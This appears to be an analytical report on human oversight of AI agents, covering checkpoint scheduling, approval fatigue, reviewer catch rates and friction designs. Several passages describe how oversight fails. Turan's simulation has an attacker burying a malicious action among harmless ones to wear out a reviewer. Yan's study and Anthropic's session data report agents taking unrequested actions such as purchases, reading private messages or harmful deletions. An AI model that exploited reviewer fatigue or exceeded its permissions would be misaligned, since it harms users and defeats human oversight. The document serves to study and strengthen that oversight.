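From a verified step 3, the user can skip step 4 and check next at step 5. Step 4 is the first to fail with probability 0.15, and then there is one step to inspect and two to redo. Step 5 is the first to fail with probability 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275, and then there are two steps to inspect and one to redo:

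T(3, 5) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 2 + T(3, 5)) + 0.1275 × (2 + 1 + 1.53)

This gives 2.03 / 0.85, or about 2.39. If the user checks at step 4 instead, the time is

T(3, 4) = 1 + 0.85 × 1.53 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + T(3, 4))

which gives 2.60 / 0.85, or about 3.06. (It would be 2.96 if the user switched to the cheaper schedule after an error.) So the best next check is at step 5.

A check at step 4 nearly always adds a unit of work and seldom saves one. It avoids redoing step 5 when step 4 was wrong (15% of the time) and avoids inspecting step 4 when only step 5 was wrong (about 13% of the time).

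Other inputs also affect the spacing of checks, as one would expect. When Zhou and colleagues simulated a task with four unreliable steps in the middle, the checks clustered there. Checks were farther apart when confirmation was slower, or when diagnosis or redoing was faster.

### The experiment

Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedule on 48 people from a university. Each person supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played the cooking game Overcooked. They did each type of task twice, once with checks at the calculated points and once with a single check at the end. The simulated agent's errors came from failures of real agents, such as choosing a tomato instead of an onion.

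With the calculated checks, participants averaged 229 seconds per task, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds with one check at the end. Time fell by 17% for shopping, 16% for Overcooked and 7% for image editing. Participants spent more time confirming in total, but each confirmation was 38% shorter because they had fewer steps to consider. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, and 77% disagreed that the checks disrupted their work.

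The benefit of intermediate checks depended heavily on when the error occurred. They reduced the time taken by about 29% if the error came early and by about 2% if it came in the middle. If it came late, they increased the time by 4.5%, since the earlier checks had found nothing and there was little left to redo.

In practice the average saving would probably be smaller, because every task in the main comparison contained an error. At the success rates Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of runs would contain no error, and extra checks would only add time to those runs.

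The number of checks may also matter more than their exact positions. Zhou and colleagues ran 5,000 simulated tasks for each of many schedules that placed checks at random. The best of these used as many checks as the calculated schedule and were only slightly slower. A company that cannot estimate every success rate could therefore get most of the benefit by choosing a sensible number of checks.

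### What the calculation leaves out

The formula has no term for an error that the reviewer overlooks, so in it confirmation takes time but always gives the right answer. Yet in 5 of the 40 trials in Zhou and colleagues' first study, people failed to identify an error. In two of these, the agent had picked a hotel that was slightly too expensive but better connected, and it was unclear whether that was wrong. In the other three, people saw that the cooking game had gone wrong but could not find the first mistake.

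A missed error also affects later parts of the calculation. Once the user has approved a step, the model treats everything before it as correct, so a later search for the mistake would start past it. Missed errors also distort the agent's estimated success rate, which Zhou and colleagues suggest starting from benchmark results and updating with each observed success or failure. If the starting estimate is equivalent to nine successes in ten attempts, forty more apparent successes raise it from 90% to 98%. The system would count any overlooked error as a success, and would then ask the reviewer less often.

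The formula also counts only time, so it treats a wrong payment as no worse than a wrong search if both take equally long to redo. If step 5 in the five-step example sends a payment and step 4 was wrong, the payment does damage worth L units on top of the lost time. Only the schedule that skips the check at step 4 carries this risk, which adds about 0.18 × L to its expected loss. That schedule was previously better by 0.67 units, so the check at step 4 becomes worthwhile once L exceeds about 3.8. If one unit is ten seconds of the clerk's time, that is roughly 30 cents.

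Zhou and colleagues recognise this problem and propose that the cost of an error also include money and risk. They suggest that future work explore mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions regardless of the agent's estimated accuracy.

Their results also depend on the accuracy they assume. In the experiment, each step succeeded 87.5% of the time for shopping, 91% for image editing and 93% for Overcooked, and the benchmark results they cite come from models as old as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. In a simulated 16-step task, the best schedule has a check at nearly every step if the success rate per step is 70% or lower. Above 80%, the number of checks falls quickly. At 99%, only the final check remains, although about 15% of such runs would still contain an error.

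In the five-step example, if steps 4 and 5 succeed 99% of the time, going straight to step 5 takes about 1.08 units of time and stopping at step 4 takes about 2.06, so the extra check almost doubles the remaining time. It would be worthwhile only if a payment based on a wrong step 4 did more than about 97 units of damage, up from 3.8. At ten seconds a unit, that is still only about €8 of the clerk's time. More accurate agents therefore remove the case for checks that only save time, but a check before a payment of several thousand euros remains worthwhile if the clerk can still spot the error. The formula does not predict whether people will spot errors this rare.

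Claude Code use has moved in the direction the model predicts. According to Anthropic, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks of the company's own staff doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But users may also misjudge how much checking a task needs. Some of Zhou and colleagues' participants expected a shopping cart task to need few checks because it seemed trivial, even though the agent often failed at it.

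### A reviewer with limited attention

Both the expected-cost rule and Zhou and colleagues' formula treat the reviewer as equally good at every check. Turan models a reviewer who gets worse as requests accumulate:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here n is the number of requests so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. Up to that capacity, the reviewer catches every dangerous action. Each further request lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 would catch 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th request and 20% from the 65th onwards.

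Turan applied this model to the same 125 coding actions, 83 of which Turan had labelled as dangerous. Guard software gave each action a risk score, sent those above a threshold to the simulated reviewer and let the rest proceed. With a high threshold, dangerous actions get through because nobody reviews them. With a low one, they get through because the reviewer is worn out. The best threshold lies in between:

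| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These results come from a simulation with no human reviewers. As Turan acknowledges, the conclusion that reviewing everything is worse follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. Real reviewers also make mistakes when fresh, and they recover after a break, which the model leaves out. Two thirds of the simulated actions were dangerous, so a company should not take 64% as a target. The simulation does show that the simple rule fails to account for how each request reduces the attention left for later ones.

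For the wholesaler, this cost could exceed the cost of the review itself. Suppose the clerk reviews twenty payments of €14,200 a day and catches 60% of errors. The company then starts sending her a hundred payments of €600 a day as well, and her catch rate falls to 50% on all payments. Reviewing each small payment saves €1.50 and costs €1, so the hundred reviews gain €50. But her lower catch rate on the large payments adds €142 in expected losses. The company would be better off not sending her the small payments.

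An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, with a capacity of 25, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions when the guard sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer. When the guard sent only 26%, no attack succeeded until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions. Beyond that point, the reviewer tired in this case too, so selective review forced the attacker to add more harmless actions but did not stop a persistent one.

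### What users want from a check-in

People also ask for pauses that would neither save time nor prevent a loss. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals at their own institution to write instructions for a project lasting several months, once for a human colleague and once for an AI system. The instructions for the AI averaged 346 words, compared with 175 for the human. Participants worried that the AI would pick a direction and pursue it without stopping to reflect.

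About half of them wrote rules for when the AI should check in. One wanted a daily report on what it had learned, where it was stuck, what it would do next and whether its thinking had changed, but wanted to hear about uncertainties immediately. Another, who was planning a literature review, told the AI to wait for approval of its search criteria before searching. A third wanted a progress document with prototypes and screen recordings every 24 hours.

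Four participants hoped that check-ins would slow the AI down enough for them to keep up with it. In Zhou and colleagues' model, such a delay is only a drawback. But a manager who has followed a project every week can judge the result better than one who first sees it after three months. A daily report can therefore be worthwhile even when it reveals no error.

But participants did not want constant contact. They liked that they could give an AI blunt instructions without the social effort of managing a colleague. Petridis and colleagues conclude that check-ins should be easy to deal with, not too frequent, and timed to milestones or real ambiguities. They also suggest that the AI make the user's decision easier while it waits. For example, if it is unsure whether to include unpublished papers in a literature review, it could outline one version with them and one without.

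Nobody has tested these proposals yet. The participants were early adopters of AI at one large technology company, and they wrote their rules without running an agent on the project. In practice, a manager who asks for a daily report may well stop reading it after two weeks.

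## Do people catch errors at checkpoints?

The wholesaler's calculations were based on a guess that the clerk catches 60% of errors. If the true rate is much lower, many of the checkpoints are a waste of time. Studies of people supervising AI agents have measured catch rates from about 14% to 76%. The lowest rate comes from the largest experiment, which was also the closest to everyday use in how rarely errors occurred.

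### A dangerous command among ordinary requests

In its manual mode, Claude Code needs the user's approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment the company ran before it replaced most of these approval prompts with an automated check. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. This is a planted error, a mistake that researchers put into the work to see whether reviewers notice it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered.

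Only 143 of the 1,053 testers refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. With so many testers, chance could shift that figure by only about two percentage points either way. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Reviewing the wholesaler's average payment breaks even at a catch rate of 10%, so it would be worthwhile at 17% but not at 5%.

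The fall looks like approval fatigue, but it has other possible causes. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Anthropic does not report whether it chose at random when each tester would see the command. If it did not, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have included more people who click quickly. A reviewer who has seen 50 harmless requests also has some reason to expect that the next one will be harmless. A break might help a tired reviewer but not one who has learned to expect harmless requests.

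The setting may have made the testers less careful than they would be at work. They were not working on their own projects, and approving the command could not run anything dangerous. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners who use agents, and 82% said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. But people often take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and the testers had no deadline of their own to meet. The rate at work could be higher or lower than 13.6%.

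It is also unclear how much the testers knew about the commands. Anthropic calls them professional testers in its text but "paid developers" in a chart caption, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The announcement includes no examples of the dangerous commands, so outsiders cannot judge how obvious the danger was. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was promoting a replacement for human review.

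The share of harmless requests that the testers refused is also missing. Ordinary Claude Code users refuse about 3% of all prompts. If the testers behaved similarly, those who had already answered 50 prompts were barely more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a harmless one.

Some evidence suggests that people approve harmful actions on their own projects, not only in test environments. Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, comparable to deleting rows from a live database. This figure is not a catch rate, because a model did the grading and the sessions were already suspicious.

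### Why other experiments found higher rates

People did much better in the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions and allowed 94% of the actions that the tasks required.

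Even this may understate how well they did. Thirty of the 34 approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, the group blocked 68% of the unrequested actions.

The task was easier than reviewing a coding agent for three reasons. Yan described each action in plain language, with the amount or the recipient. The session took about 11 minutes, including the questionnaires. Participants had also just answered questions about what they would let an assistant do, which probably made them more wary.

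| Study | Reviewers | How common the errors were | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One command per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people with basic Python skills or better | A hidden defect in 2 of 6 tasks | 39% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 volunteers | Half of all requests | 45% |
| Yan, some actions already allowed by a model | 44 people outside software | 7 of 10 requests | 54% |
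| Yan, every action | 34 people outside software | 7 of 18 requests | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fuller screen | 20 volunteers | Half of all requests | 76% |

People may catch more errors when errors are common, but the studies differ in too many other ways to show it. For example, people need special knowledge to judge a command or a program but not a lounge pass. Yan's two groups are a fairer comparison because they saw the same seven unrequested actions. In one group, a model had already let eight harmless actions through, so people faced fewer prompts and should have refused most of them. They still did no better than the group that saw everything, perhaps because 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone.

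Anthropic's experiment is the most worrying comparison for a clerk who approves two hundred payments a day, because she too sees mostly harmless requests. But a payment with a supplier's name and an amount is easier to read than a shell command, so the experiment's 13.6% figure doesn't predict how she would do.

### Approval fatigue in everyday use

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users accept 97% of approval prompts. In March 2026, its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave the figure as 93%. The company sees such rates as a sign that many people approve without reading, although it thinks most prompts are for safe, routine commands.

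The acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether people catch errors. Suppose one request in a hundred deserves a refusal. A perfect reviewer would accept 99% of requests. Someone who refused 3% at random would accept 97%, but would catch only about 3% of the bad ones. The rise in acceptance from 93% to 97% may have happened because users became less attentive or because Claude proposed fewer bad actions.

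People's settings are better evidence. Among Claude Code users, 62% have at some point turned the prompts off entirely or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, citing an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and that the share rises with experience. Some of these users have presumably decided that their work is safe enough, but others have given up all the prompts because there were too many.

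*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking. Because the analysis covers only cases where something went wrong, it can't be used to estimate how often automatic approval does harm.

Developers differ in how carefully they say they read approval prompts. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 107 people answered questions about these prompts and could choose several answers. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% skimmed them, and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that otherwise "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of being faster.

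About 77% of them also said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at requests they did not expect. If so, a tired reviewer might still notice the worst commands. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's result, in which 86% of testers approved a clearly dangerous command. Some people may never notice what kind of request they are looking at.

People can choose to be asked and still approve most requests. A third group in Yan's experiment, of 35 people, set their own rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, by marking each "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about actions beyond the task, they approved 67% of them, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action. The comparison is imperfect because the third group's "never" rules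 had already blocked some requests, and Yan had assigned later recruits only to that group. Still, most of the unrequested actions that went ahead did so because a person had just approved them.

### Why people reject more plans

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests to carry out a single action. Anthropic cites this as evidence that users examine plans more closely. That may be right, because a plan is written in ordinary language and arrives once, before the user has started doing something else, while a request to approve an action may follow dozens of others the same afternoon.

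But plans may also be wrong more often. An agent that writes a plan has to guess what the user wants, while a request to run the tests leaves little to disagree about. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they step in when an agent is working. The most common reason, chosen by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% chose a risky or destructive command. A plan could therefore reveal most of the problems that developers report.

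Rejecting a plan can also be a normal way to improve it. *Choose a permission mode*, a page of Claude Code's documentation, lists four answers to a finished plan. Three approve it, and the fourth, "Keep planning", sends the user's comments to Claude so it can revise the plan. A user who likes the plan but wants to add a step must therefore choose the same answer as a user who thinks it is hopeless. Anthropic does not say whether its 39% figure includes such cases, but it very likely does.

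For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers. The developers described going through several rounds with the agent, drafting plans together and questioning its choices, such as its folder layout. They did this early so they would have less to review and repair later.

Part of the gap arises because one plan covers a whole task, which may involve dozens of prompts. If users refused each prompt independently 3% of the time, a task with 16 prompts would have about a 39% chance of at least one refusal. Measured per task, there would then be no difference between plans and prompts.

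Researchers could separate these explanations by planting a known flaw in a plan, as Anthropic planted a dangerous command, and counting how many people noticed it. The rejection rate alone is a reason for companies to try plan reviews, but it does not measure what share of bad plans a reviewer would stop.

### Hidden defects in finished work

In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers handing over an agent's finished code missed most of the hidden defects, usually with high confidence. They did so despite having more time and more to look at than someone answering a prompt.

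The experiment had two rounds of three short Python tasks. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with a visible failure, and one with a hidden, or silent, defect. Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three programs had performed. They fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round (27.8%) and in 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%).

In one task, the agent had to add up a gym member's charges and refunds, but its program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the error, nor would a test with a cancelled charge, even though that test seems reasonable. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero but the program would still show the full charge.

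Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got in each task:

| What participants did | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied tests | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the defect | 10 | 18 |

(The last row includes two defects that people fixed without a targeted test.)

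Almost everyone checked something. Many of the checks were too general to help, such as asking the agent to "check" its own code. The number of people who did extra checks hardly changed between rounds, but in the second round they were much better at interpreting what they found. They also seem to have chosen better checks, though that difference could be due to chance.

The feedback is a likely reason for the improvement. One participant felt sure of all three tasks but failed one, and from then on suspected a trap and checked more thoroughly. Practice may also have helped, so the experiment cannot show how much the feedback contributed. At work, people may not learn for months that a program they approved was wrong, if they learn at all.

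Even with feedback, confidence remained a poor guide to whether people had caught an error. On the tasks with silent defects, average confidence was 4.17 out of 5 in the first round and 4.09 in the second. People's ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, but only for comparing the same person's work across tasks. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the task where they caught it. A manager might therefore learn more by asking "Did you check this one more carefully than usual?" than "Are you sure?"

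### After a visible failure

An obvious mistake by the agent seems to make people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the defect came in the task right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between.

The natural explanation is that a single success restores reviewers' trust after a failure. If so, reviewers are most alert just after an obvious error and have lost much of that alertness by the time a less obvious one occurs.

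The samples are very small, however. The 24 tasks came from 12 people and the 11 tasks from six. One success in eleven is compatible with a true rate of up to about 40%. The tasks also varied widely in difficulty. Participants fixed the refund defect in 9 of 12 attempts, but only 1 of 12 fixed a program that wrongly merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive. The gap between 50% and 9.1% remained after they adjusted for difficulty, and in a test that treated each person as a unit, the probability of such a difference arising by chance was about 5%. Overall, people caught roughly 40% of silent defects whether or not a visible failure had come earlier in the round.

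This result is a reason to doubt that one embarrassing incident will keep reviewers careful for long, but it is not a sound basis for a company's review schedule.

### Careful with code, less careful with commands

People who review one kind of work closely may approve another kind without close review. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 105 developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, but 64 of them (61%) also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 67% among developers who reviewed code less carefully. This difference was not statistically significant, but the groups were small enough that the survey could have missed a moderate difference.

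Wu and colleagues asked about seven types of action, and the 61% includes every developer who often approved at least one of them without close review. The figure is less worrying than it sounds, because quickly approving a familiar, harmless action can be reasonable. But some of the actions were serious. 21% of developers often approved the reading of passwords and other sensitive files without close review, and 36% did so for access to the internet or connected tools.

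Reviewing code and approving commands require different kinds of judgement. Code reviewers see the changed lines on the screen after the changes are made, and can return to them later. Approving a command means predicting what it will do, often in the middle of other work, and its effects may never appear in the code. This difference may explain why developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of changes) less often approved four of the riskier types of action without close review. Cautious people may also be more likely both to inspect diffs and to review risky actions closely.

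Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The association remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. They suggest that some developers may have shifted their attention from approving actions to watching the agent and interrupting it, which 57% said they did. All of these figures are self-reported, and nobody checked them against logs.

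### What it takes to catch an error

Catching an error takes time, and much of that time may look like inactivity. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants did not type for 62% of the task when they fixed a silent defect, compared with 43% when they missed it. They were probably reading and thinking. A company that judges its reviewers by clicks and edits could easily conclude that its best reviewers are doing the least work.

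Developers look for ways to save this time. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that some assume the agent followed its plan, so they check the plan instead of the work. Some take passing tests as proof that the code is correct. Others skim the agent's output or its summary for anything odd. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for one company, so the interviews don't establish how common these habits are.

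The shortcuts are understandable, because each time the agent fixes a mistake it may change something else, and the developer has to read everything again. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce. But each shortcut fails when the substitute doesn't show an error that is in the work itself. The silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment were designed to pass the supplied tests, so a reviewer who relied on those tests was certain to miss them.

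More time does not help someone who lacks the relevant knowledge. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners in Python fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers fixed 39% and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which suggests that being good at delegating to an agent does not make someone able to judge its work.

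Agents make this gap easy to overlook, because they let people produce things they could not have made themselves. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed a developer who had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier. The developer had reviewed every line and said "they looked legit". Other interviewees felt safer when two agents gave similar answers. Agreement is some evidence that an answer is right, but two agents can make the same mistake, and a reviewer who does not know the subject cannot tell when they have.

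Finally, the reviewer needs evidence that would look different if something were wrong. Approval prompts often do not provide it. In 31 of the reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the prompt gave the user too little information about what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the one-line command does not show the instructions inside the script, so studying it for longer would not help.

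People sometimes see the evidence of an error and still miss it. In five of the tasks with silent defects, participants ran a test that exposed the problem, saw the result and did not realise what it meant. The wholesaler's clerk could make the same mistake with the €14,200 payment to the packaging supplier, even though her screen shows that the order was for €12,400. If she knows that this supplier never charges for delivery, she has reason to question the extra €1,800. Someone covering for her might assume that it was a delivery charge, and with 150 more payments waiting, either of them might not read the line.

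## Does making reviewers slow down improve their judgement?

In experiments, some kinds of friction have made people less likely to accept a wrong answer from an AI system. Their overall accuracy has improved less consistently, partly because people who question more answers also reject some correct ones.

Researchers who study how people use computers call inserted friction a "cognitive forcing function" because it makes a person reason about a decision before going on. Earlier examples come from medicine, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs. MIT Sloan's *What is beneficial friction?* recommends "speed bumps" in work with generative AI. It describes a writing task at the consulting firm Accenture in which a tool highlighted possible errors in generated text. A medium amount of friction made employees check the text more closely without slowing them much, but MIT Sloan gives no figures.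 *Exploring a Behavioral Model of “Positive Friction” in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) sorts friction by its purpose, which may be to restrain impulses, interrupt autopilot, prompt action or make room for exploration. Approvals mainly need the kind that interrupts autopilot. The paper proposes this model but reports no experiment.

### What friction asks of a reviewer

Some forms of friction are much easier than others to get through without judging the work:

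| Form | At the wholesaler | How the clerk can get past it without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | The "approve" button stays grey for 30 seconds | Read her email |
| An extra click | A second window asks "Are you sure?" | Click again |
| Her own answer first | She enters the amount she expects before seeing the agent's | Type a rough guess, then accept the agent's figure |
| A reason | She writes why the payment is right | Type "ok" |
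| An assumption | She says what the agent took for granted about the bank account | Pick any option |
| A consequence | She says what would happen if the account were wrong | Answer correctly without checking the account |

A delay gives a clerk time to review an invoice, but it doesn't give her a specific question to answer. She might spend 30 seconds comparing the invoice with the order, or she might just wait, and the software can't detect which she did. Requiring a second click protects against an accidental one, but it gives her no new information that could change her mind.

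*Worth the Wait?* (2026) found no evidence that users valued chatbot answers more when they took longer, and found that long waits made users less likely to keep asking questions. But the study measured preferences, and a delay that users dislike could still help them catch errors.

### The meal experiment

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran the best-known test of friction with AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements but identified the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time.

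Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs with friction. In "on demand", they had to click to see the suggestion. In "update", they decided first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer. In "wait", they saw a 30-second message that the AI was processing the image. Some participants had no AI help.

Friction reduced overreliance, the share of wrong AI answers that people accept. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people agreed with it 64% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and 48% of the time with friction. Friction also raised the share who picked the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, compared with 49% among people with no AI. It therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

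Over all the questions, people picked the right ingredient almost equally often with friction (57%) and without it (56%). These averages imply that friction made people slightly less accurate when the AI was right, with roughly 67% choosing correctly compared with 72% without friction. That could still be a good trade for the wholesaler, because a wrong payment costs €2,000 and a mistaken refusal about €5.

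Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three designs, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer recording an answer first over waiting. The wait may have worked because participants could see the meal on the screen and form their own answer in the meantime, which a clerk with other work open may not do.

Buçinca and colleagues also compared people by their need for cognition, which is how much they enjoy effortful thinking. Overreliance fell from 77% to 57% among the half who enjoyed it more and from 50% to 37% among the other half, though the second drop could have been chance. They conclude that friction mostly helped people who already like to think hard. The evidence is mixed, because both halves improved by similar amounts at picking the right ingredient (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%). The first half gained more only on a stricter measure that also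 required picking the best replacement.

People found the designs with friction more complex. When the advice was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The average difference in liking was small, at 3.62 out of 5 with friction and 3.78 without. This difference came from the people who enjoy thinking, who also seemed to benefit most from the friction. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) warns that a team that judges friction only by user satisfaction will end up removing whatever makes it work.

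### Questions about an AI's plan

An agent's reviewer often has to judge a plan rather than a single answer such as a meal suggestion. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, participants saw an AI's plan and the draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps), which the draft repeated.

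Participants rated how ready the work was, did a task that differed between four groups, then rated the work again and wrote feedback. The researchers checked whether participants identified the error in their feedback, or correctly reported that there was none. The control group just clicked "Proceed". The assumptions group chose at least one step of the plan and said what the AI must have assumed, picking from a list or using their own words. The what-if group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. The last group did both exercises, starting with assumptions.

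| Exercise | People | Accuracy of feedback | Overreliance | Mental demand of the exercise | Rated helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 45 | Highest | Lowest | Lowest | Lower than both together |
| Both | 59 | Second | In between | Higher than assumptions | Highest |
| None | 60 | Third | In between | Not asked | Not asked |
| What-if | 50 | Lowest | Highest | Similar to both together | Lower than both together |

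The only statistically significant difference in accuracy and overreliance was between the assumptions and what-if groups. Neither group differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed". Ghosh and colleagues call the assumptions exercise the most effective at reducing overreliance, but the experiment clearly shows only that it worked better than the what-if exercise. Overall workload did not differ significantly between the four groups.

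The result is harder to interpret because a statistical model in the study's appendix, which adjusts for differences between people, reverses the order of the groups. It estimates accuracy at 33% with the assumptions exercise, 42% with both exercises, 52% with neither and 58% with the what-if exercise. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless describe these figures as consistent with the main results. The most likely explanation is that the model counted errors as successes, since it also shows people doing better on the tasks with deliberate errors, while the main results show them doing worse. If so, the adjusted accuracy would be 67% with the assumptions exercise and 48% with neither exercise. Even then, the difference between those two groups was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

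Questions about assumptions may work better because each step of a plan takes something for granted, and a reader can check that against the task. In a separate set of 12 interviews, one person did not know how to start checking a draft. When the exercise asked about assumptions, this person went back to one step and noticed that the AI seemed to assume it had information that was not in the material.

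Predicting a consequence is harder and may not reveal whether anything is wrong. If the wholesaler's software prompts the clerk to say what would happen if the bank account were wrong, she can correctly answer that a stranger would get the money without knowing whether the account is wrong. If it prompts her to say what the agent assumed, she may realise that the agent took an email to be from the supplier, and she can check whether it was.

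But the two exercises also differed in their wording. A language model wrote the assumptions for each step of each plan, while the what-if questions came from a template. The assumptions exercise may therefore have done better partly because it asked about something specific.

Doing both exercises did not combine their benefits. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the second exercise added mental effort and divided people's attention without helping them find the basic fault in the plan. People may also have rushed the first exercise because another one followed, but the experiment cannot show whether they did.

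Even so, the people who did both exercises gave the highest ratings for helpfulness. Ghosh and colleagues also say that users found the what-if exercise more helpful than the assumptions exercise, though the difference in ratings was not significant. People may judge an exercise by how hard it makes them think, because they notice the effort but not the errors they miss. Interviewees said that what-if questions made them think more deeply, and one called them "more mental work than I expected". Participants in the main experiment tried only one version, so they had nothing to compare it with. Of the 12 interviewees, who tried both exercises separately, six preferred assumptions and four preferred what-if.

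### Other recent experiments

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) also dealt with assumptions, but its interface displayed them instead of asking people to work them out. It listed the task's requirements and the assumptions made by an agent that operates a computer. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. Reading a list of assumptions may prompt less thought than answering a question about them. But the tasks also differed from those in Ghosh and colleagues' study, so comparing the two studies cannot show whether this is the reason.

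People who record their own answer first still sometimes give it up for wrong advice. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), participants each answered 30 questions with a simulated AI adviser. For each question, they chose an answer, saw the advice, gave a final answer and then learned what was correct. Some participants were doctors making diagnoses. When their trust in the adviser was high, the doctors dropped their own diagnosis for a wrong one from the AI in 26% of the cases where they could have done so, compared with 8% when their trust was lower.

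The same researchers tested two ten-second delays on science questions, with about 30 people in each group. When people's trust was high, one version showed them the AI's advice, asked them to consider it carefully and made them wait before answering. People given this delay made fewer mistakes about when to follow the AI, and their final answers were more accurate. When trust was low, another version displayed "The AI is thinking..." before giving its advice. This was meant to make doubtful people take the advice more seriously, but it had little effect. So a delay does not always help. Because the two delays had different aims, the comparison does not show that a pause works better after the advice than before it.

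The benefit of working alone first may also depend on how much time people have. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) found that working alone first supported stronger critical thinking when people had plenty of time. The study recommends letting people use the language model from the start when they are under time pressure.

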